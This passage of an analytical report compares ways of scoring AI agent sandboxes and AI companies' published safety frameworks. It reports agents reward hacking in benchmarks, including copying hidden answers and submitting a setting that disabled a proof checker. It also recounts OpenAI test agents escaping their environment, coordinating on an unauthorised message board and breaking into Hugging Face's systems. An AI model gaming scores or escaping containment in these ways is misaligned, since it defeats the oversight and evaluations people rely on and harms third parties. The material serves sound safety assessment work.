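Fahmy also lists seven kinds of harm and names the layers that defend against each. Data theft counts as addressed only if the filesystem, network and credentials layers all have a strength of at least 2. The filesystem layer limits what the agent can read, the network layer limits where the agent can send data, and the credentials layer prevents it from seeing keys. If only one or two of the three reach 2, the result is "partial".

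Fahmy's rule is sometimes too strict. Under it, a sandbox with no network device gets only "partial" if the agent can see its passwords, though he advises buyers that disabling the network eliminates data theft in one step. He also tells assessors to keep the calculated result even when they disagree with it.

The rule can also be too lenient, because it doesn't cover how fine-grained a control is or what is on any list. A firewall that the agent can't bypass counts towards "addressed" even if its list of permitted sites includes one where anybody can upload a file.

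### A worked score for E2B

E2B is a commercial service that runs agents in microVMs in the cloud. Fahmy scores its layers, from 1 to 7, as 4.1, 4.2, 4.1, 2.2, 1.1, a dash and 1.1. Applying the taxonomy's rules to the strength scores gives these results, with destruction split into local and remote:

| Harm | Minimum strength | E2B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Filesystem 2, network 2, credentials 2 | 4, 2, 1 | Partial |
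| Malicious code in software the agent installs or builds | Filesystem 2, network 2, observability 2 | 4, 2, 1 | Partial |
| Destruction on the machine | Isolation 2, filesystem 2 | 4, 4 | Addressed |
| Destruction in remote systems | Network 2, action governance 2 | 2, – | Partial |
| Reaching other systems | Network 2, isolation 2 | 2, 4 | Addressed |
| Effects that outlast the sandbox | Isolation 2, filesystem 2, action governance 2 | 4, 4, – | Partial |
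| Escape from the sandbox | Isolation 3, resources 2 | 4, 4 | Addressed |
| Exhausting the machine | Resources 2, isolation 2 | 4, 4 | Addressed |

E2B addresses three of the seven harms fully and four partially. It addresses data theft only partially because it passes secrets to the agent as ordinary variables, which the agent can read freely. Fahmy scores this handling of secrets 1, but the score under his guide is 0 when the agent can see all its credentials. Another assessor might reasonably choose 0, and data theft would still count as partially addressed.

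The dash for action governance is ambiguous. Fahmy uses a dash both when a layer is outside a product's scope and when he has no evidence about it. The scoring rules count a dash as 0, so a layer that hasn't been shown to exist gets the same score as one that is absent.

E2B's score also reflects its strongest settings. When a product has several modes, Fahmy scores the strongest and mentions the weakest in a note. He assumes that the customer has switched on any network filter that is off by default. He believes that the most common setup combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and visible credentials, and he calls it "a false sense of security". An assessor testing a company's agent would have to score the settings that company uses.

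### Stacking products

No product that Fahmy scored covers all seven layers well, so he recommends combining them and taking the higher score at each layer. His main example adds Warden, a tool that applies rules to an agent's actions, to E2B:

| Layer | Strength of E2B | Strength of Warden | Strength of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Resource limits | 4 | 0 | 4 |
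| Filesystem | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Network | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Credentials | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Action governance | – | 2 | 2 |
| Observability | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Every layer now has a strength of at least 2, so all seven harms count as addressed. Warden is a Stakpak product. The taxonomy's GitHub repository is under the account kajogo777, whose profile describes its owner as Stakpak's founder, so Fahmy's main example of a complete stack depends on his own company's product.

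Taking the maximum is correct only if every action passes through the stronger product, which is also what a reference monitor requires. This can fail in several ways:

- **Separate routes.** Fahmy suggests running trusted work in an agent's local sandbox and sending untrusted work to a cloud service. For example, a developer could combine E2B with the sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which he scores 3 for isolation and a dash for resource limits. The maximum is 4 on both layers. But a program that runs on the developer's laptop never passes through E2B, so it could still use up all the laptop's memory.
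- **Leftover access.** A developer adds Warden to keep a database password away from the agent but forgets to remove the copy that E2B already passes to it. The credentials layer still deserves a 1 at most.
- **Dependence.** If Warden runs inside the virtual machine and the agent has administrator rights there, the agent may be able to switch Warden off.

When work is divided between two products, the assessor should score each route separately. If someone insists on one number, the assessor should use the lower score at each layer, because an attacker will choose the weaker route.

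Using the maximum can also understate the protection a stack provides. Fahmy combines Claude Code's sandbox with nono, an open-source tool that restricts agents on a developer's own machine. The pair gets the same scores as nono alone, though an attacker might have to defeat two barriers. The second barrier helps less if both can fail together. Both tools get a 3 for isolation because they rely on the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw could defeat both.

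### The evidence behind the scores

Fahmy reports scores for 26 products and says this version is pending community review. Nearly all the entries rest on documentation rather than hands-on tests, according to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* (2026), a column by the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments.

The taxonomy gives each product one of four evidence levels: "verified" for hands-on testing, "source-code", "docs" for official documentation, and "inferred" for indirect evidence such as blog posts. Fahmy asks for a person to review any score based on "docs" or "inferred" evidence. He also tells assessors to ignore planned features and not to raise a score because a company has a SOC 2 report. Still, someone who sees only "4/4/4/2/1/-/1" can't tell how good the evidence was.

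The project includes `ast-probe`, a program that an assessor runs inside a sandbox to replace documents with tests. It checks all seven layers without deleting anything or sending credentials out, then produces a score in the same format. Running it inside a stack is a good way to check whether the maximum is right. Fahmy also suggests running it whenever the settings change, so developers notice if a safeguard disappears.

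Fahmy prefers the probe's results to scores based on documents, but he lists several cases in which it gets the answer wrong or can't give one:

- It can mistake a virtual machine with an ordinary kernel for no isolation at all and give it a 0.
- It can't see monitoring that runs outside the sandbox, although an agent would find such monitoring harder to disable.
- It may give a high score for action governance to a container that merely has a read-only filesystem and no administrator rights.
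- If the sandbox contains no credentials, it has nothing to test and reports the layer as not assessed.

The last result corresponds to "not shown", which describes it more accurately than a 0 or a 4 would. Because of the other results, an assessor should check a surprising score against the configuration before publishing it.

### SideKernel's yes/no benchmark

Prasakis (2026) uses yes/no tests in *SideKernel* to compare sandboxes for coding agents on Apple computers. He built one of the sandboxes, also called SideKernel, because he suspected that inconvenience was discouraging people from using them. In his informal survey of 80 people, 68 used coding agents, but only 26 of those currently used a sandbox and 35 never had. The 33 current and former sandbox users complained most often about setting everything up from scratch, getting network connections to work, and sharing files with the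 host machine.

Prasakis turned these complaints into 23 tests. A sandbox passes a test only if it has a built-in mechanism for the task, meaning a feature that users can find in the official documentation or the product's interface. For example, a sandbox passes if users can block outside traffic through its own settings, but not if they have to write rules in the host's firewall.

To qualify for the comparison, a sandbox had to run locally on a recent Apple computer, use a microVM and offer an interactive command line. Prasakis originally wanted only open-source products too, but dropped that condition so that he could include Docker Sandboxes, the best-known competitor. Six products qualified. He couldn't get one of them, VibeBox, to work, and scored the other five:

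| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis concedes that the score measures whether a sandbox has a feature built in, not how easy the feature is to use. For example, one sandbox opens network ports automatically, while another requires the user to choose them before the sandbox starts, and both can pass the same test. He records these differences in "friction notes", which never change a result. Because he was testing his own product, he wanted to keep his opinion of what is easy out of the score.

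The tests' wording didn't stop Prasakis from using some discretion. One file-sharing test requires that a file become available inside the sandbox without any command on the host machine. Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and SmolVM all need such a command, yet Prasakis passed them. His leniency favoured his competitors, but a second assessor who followed the written rule would take a point from each of the three and rank SideKernel above Docker Sandboxes, 19 to 18.

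The totals are also a poor measure of safety. Only five of the 23 tests are mainly about safeguards: logging the sites contacted, blocking outside traffic, permitting only listed sites, storing the agent's own credentials securely, and storing other secrets securely. Docker Sandboxes passes all five, but SideKernel passes only two, the same number as each of the three products that scored 12 overall. Some of SideKernel's other points come from features that create security risks. For example, it automatically makes network ports in the sandbox available on the host, and Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use them to expose harmful services.

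He fixed the criteria for passing before each round of testing, but his method lets him add or change tests while he improves SideKernel. A product developed alongside its own benchmark tends to score well on it. SideKernel has not had a formal security review.

### Failures that isolation leaves in place

Researchers also use sandboxes to test what agents can do. An agent sometimes gets a high score by exploiting the test instead of solving the task, which is known as reward hacking. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of isolation prevent it.

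The researchers drew on more than 31,000 public runs from three benchmarks, and people reviewed 456 of them in detail. Of the reviewed runs, 69% contained reward hacking, but some came from deliberate attempts to provoke it, so this isn't an estimate for agents in general. The researchers sorted the failures into seven types. They then used a mathematical model of the scoring process and the reviewed runs to check what each of six standard isolation measures would have prevented on its own.

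The most effective measure was to run the scoring software in a separate environment from the agent. That removed most of the exposure to four of the seven types. But none of the six measures reduced two of the others:

- **Failing open:** the system treats a result as acceptable when a check crashes or is missing.
- **Weak success criteria:** the result meets the written test without accomplishing the intended task.

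Two runs show how an agent can cheat even when the scoring software runs separately. In one, an agent had to match records that referred to the same telecom customer or company. It found the hidden answers in a public repository, put them into the required format and received full marks. The scoring software examined only the finished file, so it couldn't detect the copying. In the other, an agent had to write a mathematical proof. The files it submitted included a setting that turned off part of the proof checker, and the separate scoring environment applied it.

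A sandbox could score 4 for isolation in both cases. An assessor checking whether the test results are trustworthy therefore needs further criteria, such as "if any check doesn't finish, the run receives no score". That rule would deal with failing open, but weak success criteria are harder to fix with a structural safeguard because someone has to judge what the task was meant to achieve.

Zheng and colleagues also distinguish between a task having a weakness and an agent using it. Another agent solved the record-matching task honestly, although the same answers were available online. Their software gives one of four verdicts: the run stayed within the rules, the task exposes a weakness, the agent broke the rules, or the evidence is inconclusive. It distinguished exposure from use with 96% accuracy using records from the surrounding infrastructure, compared with 36% for a detector that read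 only the transcript of the agent's actions. This gives assessors a good reason to ask for the host machine's logs as well as the agent's.

### What enforced restrictions cost

Developers may leave restrictions off because they fear that the agent will become less useful. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this cost with Boundary-Bench, a tool that adds security restrictions to existing tests of coding agents. They ran 12 agents on 89 tasks, three times each, at three levels:

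1. **Open:** the agent has administrator rights, an unrestricted network connection and a writable filesystem.
2. **No administrator rights:** the agent runs as an ordinary user, with nothing else changed.
3. **Strict:** the agent can reach only listed addresses, can write only to a small part of the filesystem and can't regain administrator rights.

The operating system enforces the restrictions without notifying the agent. Before each run, automatic probes confirm that every restriction is active, and the run doesn't start if one is missing. Developers could use the same kind of presence test outside research.

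Under the strict level, all 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by far the most, by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success, at 18.3 points, and GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost, at 16.0%. Davidovich and colleagues don't treat these figures as a ranking, given three attempts per task and no margins of error.

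For the two agents with published figures at every level, losing administrator rights did most or all of the damage to success:

| Agent | Open | No administrator rights | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks completed | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna: cost of attempting all 89 tasks once | $13.28 | $14.25 | $15.41 |
| Grok 4.5: tasks completed | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| Grok 4.5: cost of attempting all 89 tasks once | $46.20 | $81.59 | $123.49 |

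With Luna's administrator rights already removed, restricting its network and filesystem access lowered its success rate by only another 2.7 points. Grok's success rate rose slightly at that step, probably by chance, but it cost half as much again to run. These results suggest that a company whose agents already run without administrator rights might be able to add the other restrictions without the agents failing many more tasks.

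Some of the lost tasks could not be completed within the rules, because seven of the 89 required an action that the strict level forbids. The other 82 remained solvable. The benchmark's own solutions still worked for 50 of them, and the researchers wrote new solutions for the remaining 32.

Faulty scoring also slightly exaggerated the loss. Five tasks had checks that required irrelevant details. Correcting them raised success under the strict level on two tasks, from 0% to 80.6% on one and from 0% to 19.4% on the other. This adds about 1.1 points to the average agent's success rate across all 89 tasks.

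The experiment measures the loss that restrictions cause but not how much harm they prevent. A company deciding whether to accept an 18-point loss would still need to test how effective the restrictions are.

### Scoring OpenAI's sandbox after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Coder's chief executive then tried to score OpenAI's environment with the taxonomy, using only public information. TechRadar published these results:

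| Layer | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | None | OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated" but named no mechanism |
| Resource limits | None | Not mentioned |
| Filesystem | None | Not mentioned |
| Network | About 2 | The public description of the boundary |
| Credentials | 0 or 1 | The course of the incident |
| Action governance | 0 or 1 | OpenAI had removed guardrails to measure the agents' full ability |
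| Observability | Partial | Logs existed, but nobody connected them with the break-in quickly |

Only the network layer received a single number, and some of the other scores are doubtful. The credentials score relies on what happened in Hugging Face's systems, but that layer concerns the secrets inside OpenAI's sandbox. The action governance score may come from confusing the sandbox with the model. Fahmy counts only limits on what a model can do and excludes guardrails that shape what it chooses to do, such as training it to refuse requests.

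The column's own scores make the result for data theft "partial". The network scores 2 and credentials score at most 1, so the filesystem score can't change the result. The column's stated reason for not counting data theft as addressed is instead that OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough. If the doubtful credentials score were changed to "not shown", the result could be either "partial" or "addressed".

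A network boundary with a strength of 2 meets the taxonomy's threshold for every harm that involves the network, but this one failed. The scale describes who or what enforces a restriction, and software that enforces it can still have flaws. An effectiveness test might have found the flaws in this boundary.

The column calls the escape a "red herring" and argues that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. That is possible, but the columnist couldn't score most of the layers, so he has little basis for judging how well OpenAI built them. He also runs a company that could benefit if customers lose confidence in their current environments. Prasakis instead concludes that the incident shows how complicated it is to contain powerful agents.

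An outside investigation confirms the break-in. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI didn't pay for the work. METR (2026) describes a several-day attack that OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The column refers to only two models, but the two accounts are compatible because many agents can run on the same model.

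The investigators focused on the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. They left out OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, so their report cannot replace an inspection of the seven layers.

The column's most useful criticism is that the taxonomy ignores what happens after a sandbox fails. The taxonomy has no layer for shutting agents down or replacing stolen credentials, and its observability score covers whether logs exist but not how soon anyone acts on them. The column suggests that this gap mattered here, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own but nobody quickly linked it to OpenAI's records.

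A scorecard could cover this gap with a criterion such as "within 15 minutes of an agent's first connection to an address that isn't on its list, an alert reaches a named person who can shut the sandbox down". The assessor would ask for the log of a recent drill, showing when that person responded.

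## Indexes that score AI companies on their safeguards

Most people can't inspect an AI company's systems to check its safeguards, but they can consult an index. Some researchers score companies' written safety policies, while others try to score what companies have done. Both groups work mostly from published material, and none of the researchers discussed below directly examined a company's code, permissions or settings.

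### Nine elements in twelve safety policies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company will identify and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Four more have joined them since. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) lists nine possible elements of such a framework and records which of the twelve published frameworks contain each one.

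All twelve frameworks describe measures against misuse of a deployed model, some form of accountability, and a way to update the framework. Eleven cover security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specify how often the company will test its models, and nine give conditions for halting deployment. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven cover how to test a model without underestimating what it can do.

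METR answers yes or no from the text of each framework, so its table shows only whether a company has stated something. A company can get a yes for saying very little. For example, METR counts xAI among the eleven companies that cover weight security, although xAI's framework says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards".

The table also goes out of date quickly. It covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its entry on halting development describes a commitment the company has since replaced.

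### Sixty-five criteria for the same companies

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, judged the same twelve companies' frameworks much more strictly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance, and these four groups have equal weight. A framework scores 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion.

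The table sets their overall scores beside the number of elements that METR found.

| Company | Elements in METR's table (of 9) | SaferAI's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
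| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The frameworks contain 89 of the 108 elements that METR looked for, or 82%, yet their median score from SaferAI is 18%. Both can be true because METR recorded whether a subject appears at all, while SaferAI judged how fully the company commits itself. No company with a missing element scored higher than one with all nine, so nine yes/no questions were enough for a rough ranking of these documents.

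Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculate that a company whose framework matched the best one on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. That score would be highest for governance (75%), where companies can borrow from other industries, and lowest for analysing risks (39%).

They conclude from the 54% that higher scores appear feasible. Each of these provisions has been adopted by at least one company, which makes it hard for the others to call any of them impossible, but no company has adopted them all. Taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion tends to select cases where the scorers were too generous, so 54% is probably a little high.

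#### Half marks for safeguards without a commitment

One of the 65 criteria concerns how precisely a company defines its safeguards against misuse. Four companies score 50% on it, for different reasons:

| Company | What its framework contains |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Detailed measures for one safety level, but only broad aims for the next level up |
| G42 | Detailed measures for three of its four risk levels |
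| OpenAI | A fairly detailed list of "potential safeguards", without a commitment to use them |
| Google DeepMind | Measures that it "may include" if a model becomes dangerous enough |

Anthropic and G42 lose marks because their measures cover only some levels. OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe measures they might take, so either company could keep its word without using any particular safeguard on its list. A reader who sees only "50%" can't tell these cases apart and might assume that half the safeguards exist.

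Two yes/no criteria would separate OpenAI from the other two companies: whether the framework names a specific safeguard for a given level of risk, and whether the company commits to using it. OpenAI would get a yes on the first and a no on the second. SaferAI generally scores "we may consider" below "we will", but the difference disappears here because gaps in coverage lower the other two companies' scores just as much.

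The scale adds to the confusion by defining 50% partly as "evidence of partial implementation", which a document about future plans can't provide. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. For example, a company could score well for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

They also acknowledge that companies may not keep their promises. xAI committed in its framework to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

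An earlier SaferAI assessment used every public document, including research papers. The researchers later narrowed the scope to the frameworks, partly because a paper may describe something a company did only once. In 2022, for instance, Anthropic described asking people to look for harmful behaviour of any kind in its models. If the practice is missing from the current framework, an outsider can't tell whether the company still does it. The narrower scope makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes the assessment a less direct measure of whether a safeguard is operating.

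None of the frameworks comes close to setting a measurable standard for how well safeguards against misuse must work, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to trick the model into ignoring its restrictions. No company scored above 10% on this criterion. An assessor who wanted to test effectiveness would therefore have to choose the pass mark.

SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 individual scores, so readers can check them for bias towards G42.

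### Thirty indicators for the White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and watermarking (marking AI-generated content so people can identify it). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the companies kept them.

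The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each using the original wording. They then searched for documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. A company got a point only if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. The average was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed more than a year before it.

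These indicators come closer than SaferAI's to testing whether safeguards are present, because they cover what a company has done as well as what it plans. But the evidence is still the company's own account. Anthropic gets the point for a programme to detect insider threats because its security standard indicates that it has one, though no outsider confirmed that the programme exists or detects threats.

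#### What a zero covers

A score of zero can mean either that a safeguard is absent or that the company has not shown it exists. This ambiguity most affects the commitment to protect model weights, which has three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

Eleven of the 16 companies met none of the three, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. Their scores for individual companies imply the lower figure.

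Some of the zeros may belong to companies to which the commitment to protect model weights barely applies. The researchers criticise the White House for asking this of firms that largely don't develop models. They gave no company full marks on this commitment, so they evidently didn't award such firms the points automatically.

The scorers did the opposite with watermarking, giving the points to companies that don't make audio or images. The average was 92% across all companies and 84% among the eight that do make them. A separate "not applicable" answer would have avoided both problems.

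#### Disagreements between the scorers

Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed each disagreement until they settled on an answer. Cohen's kappa for the two researchers' original answers would be roughly 0.51 if each answered yes about as often as in the final scores.

Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to vague commitments. One is to "empower" trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse of a company's products. To earn the point, a company must identify such a team and show that it has adequate resources or the authority to act. Two people could easily disagree about what is adequate. Only Google and Inflection passed.

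Vague wording also led to generous answers. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse there. The researchers credited any constructive step, even when the company also did something that worked against it. That makes the scoring consistent, but a yes is then weak evidence that children are safer.

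### The AI Safety Index

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The table covers three of those domains and whether each company answered the institute's survey.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
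| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public sources and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains closest to their expertise. They graded whole domains instead of single indicators, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

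This lets an expert discount a trivial indicator, which a fixed formula can't do. But the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't calculate how closely the reviewers agreed or apply their own weights.

The letter grades also make some small differences look large. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. It would probably have kept its C+ if three of the seven reviewers had graded it one step higher in one domain, for example C+ instead of C. Since the last edition, the index has also added a panel member and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. A change of one letter is therefore weak evidence that a company's safeguards have changed.

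The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies with better safeguards may be more willing to answer questions about them, but answering also helps a company's score, because it is one of the 37 indicators and gives reviewers evidence for others. xAI didn't answer this time and fell from fourth place to seventh, though reviewers also criticized it for other reasons, including a lack of evidence that it has a meaningful safety team.

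#### How many indicators could detect a structural safeguard

The definitions of the 37 indicators allow a rough sorting by subject:

| What the indicator concerns | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A technical control in the system | 4 | Watermarking; protection against fine-tuning; user privacy; internal monitoring and control |
| How the model behaves in standard tests | 4 | Four sets of safety benchmarks |
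| How the company tests its models or invites others to | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; rewards for reporting flaws |
| The company's safety framework | 4 | How it identifies and treats risks |
| Incidents and military use | 2 | How it responded when its product was linked to serious harm |
| Strategy, research, governance and openness | 17 | Whistleblowing policy; signing a code of practice; answering the survey |

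Only the first four could directly detect a structural safeguard, and user privacy is a doubtful case because its definition also covers how the company uses people's data. An outsider could check watermarking by generating an image and running a detector on it. Fine-tuning, or further training, can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. A customer allowed to fine-tune a model could test whether the company prevents this. Internal monitoring happens on the company's machines, so reviewers largely have to accept the company's account of it.

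The benchmarks come closest to measuring effectiveness, since they record what a model does when someone asks for something harmful. But they don't show whether a refusal comes from the model's training or from a separate filter, and only the filter is a structural safeguard.

Another indicator gives credit for publishing system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model. This helps assessors who want to know which rules exist only as instructions, but it could mislead readers who take a good mark for openness as a sign that something enforces those rules.

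The Future of Life Institute acknowledges most of these limits. It can't verify companies' claims independently and assumes their official reports are truthful. It treats the benchmarks as a minimum because they miss harms such as self-harm linked to chatbots. It also left out investment in protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

#### Overlap with SaferAI's assessment

The domain on safety frameworks uses indicators and evidence from SaferAI, so agreement between the two assessments of a company's framework is only partly independent confirmation.

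The indexes don't always agree. SaferAI scored Meta's framework one point higher than Google DeepMind's, while the institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C in this domain and Meta a C-. Both differences are small, and the companies may have revised their documents between the two assessments. Stelling and colleagues attribute their own ranking to Meta's firmer commitments and Google DeepMind's frequent use of phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

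### One safeguard in four indexes

Someone who wants to know whether AI companies protect their model weights would get a different impression from each index:

| Source | Result for model-weight security | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* | 11 of 12 frameworks cover it | Whether the company has stated a plan |
| Stelling and colleagues | Scores from 0% to 74% | How detailed and firm the plan is |
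| Wang and colleagues | Average of 17%; 11 of 16 companies score zero | Whether the company has published evidence of carrying it out |
| Future of Life Institute | Investment in it not assessed | Nothing, for lack of public information |

Amazon had the highest score in SaferAI's assessment because its framework has nearly three pages on security and names the encryption standards it uses. But Amazon met only one of the three White House indicators, fewer than OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. The White House study used older documents, which may explain part of the difference. The criteria also differ, since details about encryption don't count toward an indicator about insider threats.

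The results don't contradict each other, but none of them establishes that the encryption is switched on.

### Whether public evidence is a fair basis for a score

A company with a low score can object that the score is based on what it publishes and leaves out its internal safeguards, and the researchers concede much of this. Wang and colleagues say that companies may have kept their commitments without publishing proof, and that only one of the eight commitments required publication. Stelling and colleagues say that a company with strong safeguards and few documents could score below one with weaker safeguards and better documents. The Future of Life Institute finds it difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

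They also defend using public evidence as fair, because each company controls what it publishes and can therefore improve its own score. They point out that these companies made their promises in public and have said they support transparency. SaferAI's team adds that regulators and the public need something to examine before a disaster, and that its criteria cover only what companies ought to document publicly. People outside a company have no grounds for relying on an undisclosed safeguard, even if it works well.

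Security is a company's best reason for not disclosing its safeguards, since a full description of how it protects its weights could help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably reveal more without much risk. This is persuasive for disclosing that a safeguard exists, since attackers learn little from knowing that only certain employees can access the weights, but less persuasive for disclosing the details an assessor would need to confirm it.

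The companies are right that a score of zero doesn't prove a safeguard is missing. The White House study found that 11 of 16 AI companies had published too little to earn a point for protecting their model weights, which doesn't mean that those 11 leave the weights unprotected. But the companies' objection doesn't show that the undisclosed safeguards exist. A company could support that claim by letting an auditor see them in confidence.

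How to interpret a zero also depends on which safeguard the company hasn't mentioned. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. A reward scheme works only if the people who might find flaws know about it, so a company's silence is good evidence that it has no such scheme, except perhaps an invitation-only one.

Silence about sharing information with governments is much weaker evidence. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got that point, because they had published agreements with a US government institute, but other companies could have private arrangements. An index could deal with this by recording beside each criterion whether a company would have a good reason to keep the answer secret.

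High scores deserve the same scrutiny. On SaferAI's criterion for misuse safeguards, a company with nothing in its framework could probably rise from 0% to 50% without changing any of its systems. It would only have to add a few pages of measures it might take, as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's scores show.

The grades in the *AI Safety Index* suggest that a company's openness doesn't always match how well its models behave. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got an F for risk assessment, which depends heavily on what a company reveals about its testing, but a C- for current harms, where benchmarks test the models directly. Meta got a D+ for risk assessment and a D- for current harms. A reader who cares mainly about how the models behave might reverse the overall ranking of these three companies.

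The dispute mostly doesn't apply to Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, because it is meant to measure only openness. Foundation models are general-purpose models on which companies build other products. According to Wang and colleagues, the index's 100 indicators cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model's capabilities and risks, and how people use it. A developer with a low score can't fairly object that the index ignores its secret safeguards, but a high score doesn't show that a developer's safeguards are good.

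None of these indexes compares its scores with inspections of the same companies, which would be a direct way to test how well public scores predict real safeguards. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could supply some of the evidence, if the published versions still contain enough detail after companies redact them.

### Mistral and open-weight models

Mistral, a French developer, came last in the *AI Safety Index* and objected to the method. Many of its models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify them. According to *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, a report from the news agency AFP published by Boursorama, the company says the index was designed for closed models, which stay on the developer's own servers, and penalises open ones. Mistral argues that businesses using an open model decide how to configure and deploy it,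 and can build the safety controls their situation requires.

This is partly right for structural safeguards. The developer of a closed model can place a classifier between the model and its users, who cannot remove it. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without the classifier, so enforcement is up to whoever deploys the model. A hospital that runs a Mistral model behind its own access controls could have excellent safeguards that Mistral's F does not measure.

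But the argument works only for users who want safeguards. Someone who downloads a model to write malicious software won't add controls to prevent it. An open-weight developer will do badly on the indicator for protection against fine-tuning, because it can't supervise what people do with their own copies. The low mark is accurate because the model lacks that safeguard, though it may seem unfair to the developer.

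Most of the 37 indicators have little to do with whether a model is open, since any company can protect whistleblowers, test its models before release or answer a survey. Testing before release arguably matters more for open models, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies. Mistral is also one of six companies that Stelling and colleagues list as having promised a safety framework at Seoul but not published one. The Future of Life Institute was still asking Mistral for a full framework in July 2026.

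Mistral told AFP that it complies with the EU AI Act. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a response to its survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

The other companies' results don't settle whether the index penalises openness. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also publish many open-weight models, as Boursorama notes, and all three finished in the lower part of the ranking with Mistral. This is consistent with Mistral's objection. However, the institute also found that none of the four had published a full safety framework, which would lower their grades even if their models were closed. Openness alone can't explain why Mistral came last, because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C- for current harms and Mistral got an F.

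An index could meet the reasonable part of the objection by separating the developer's responsibilities from the deployer's:

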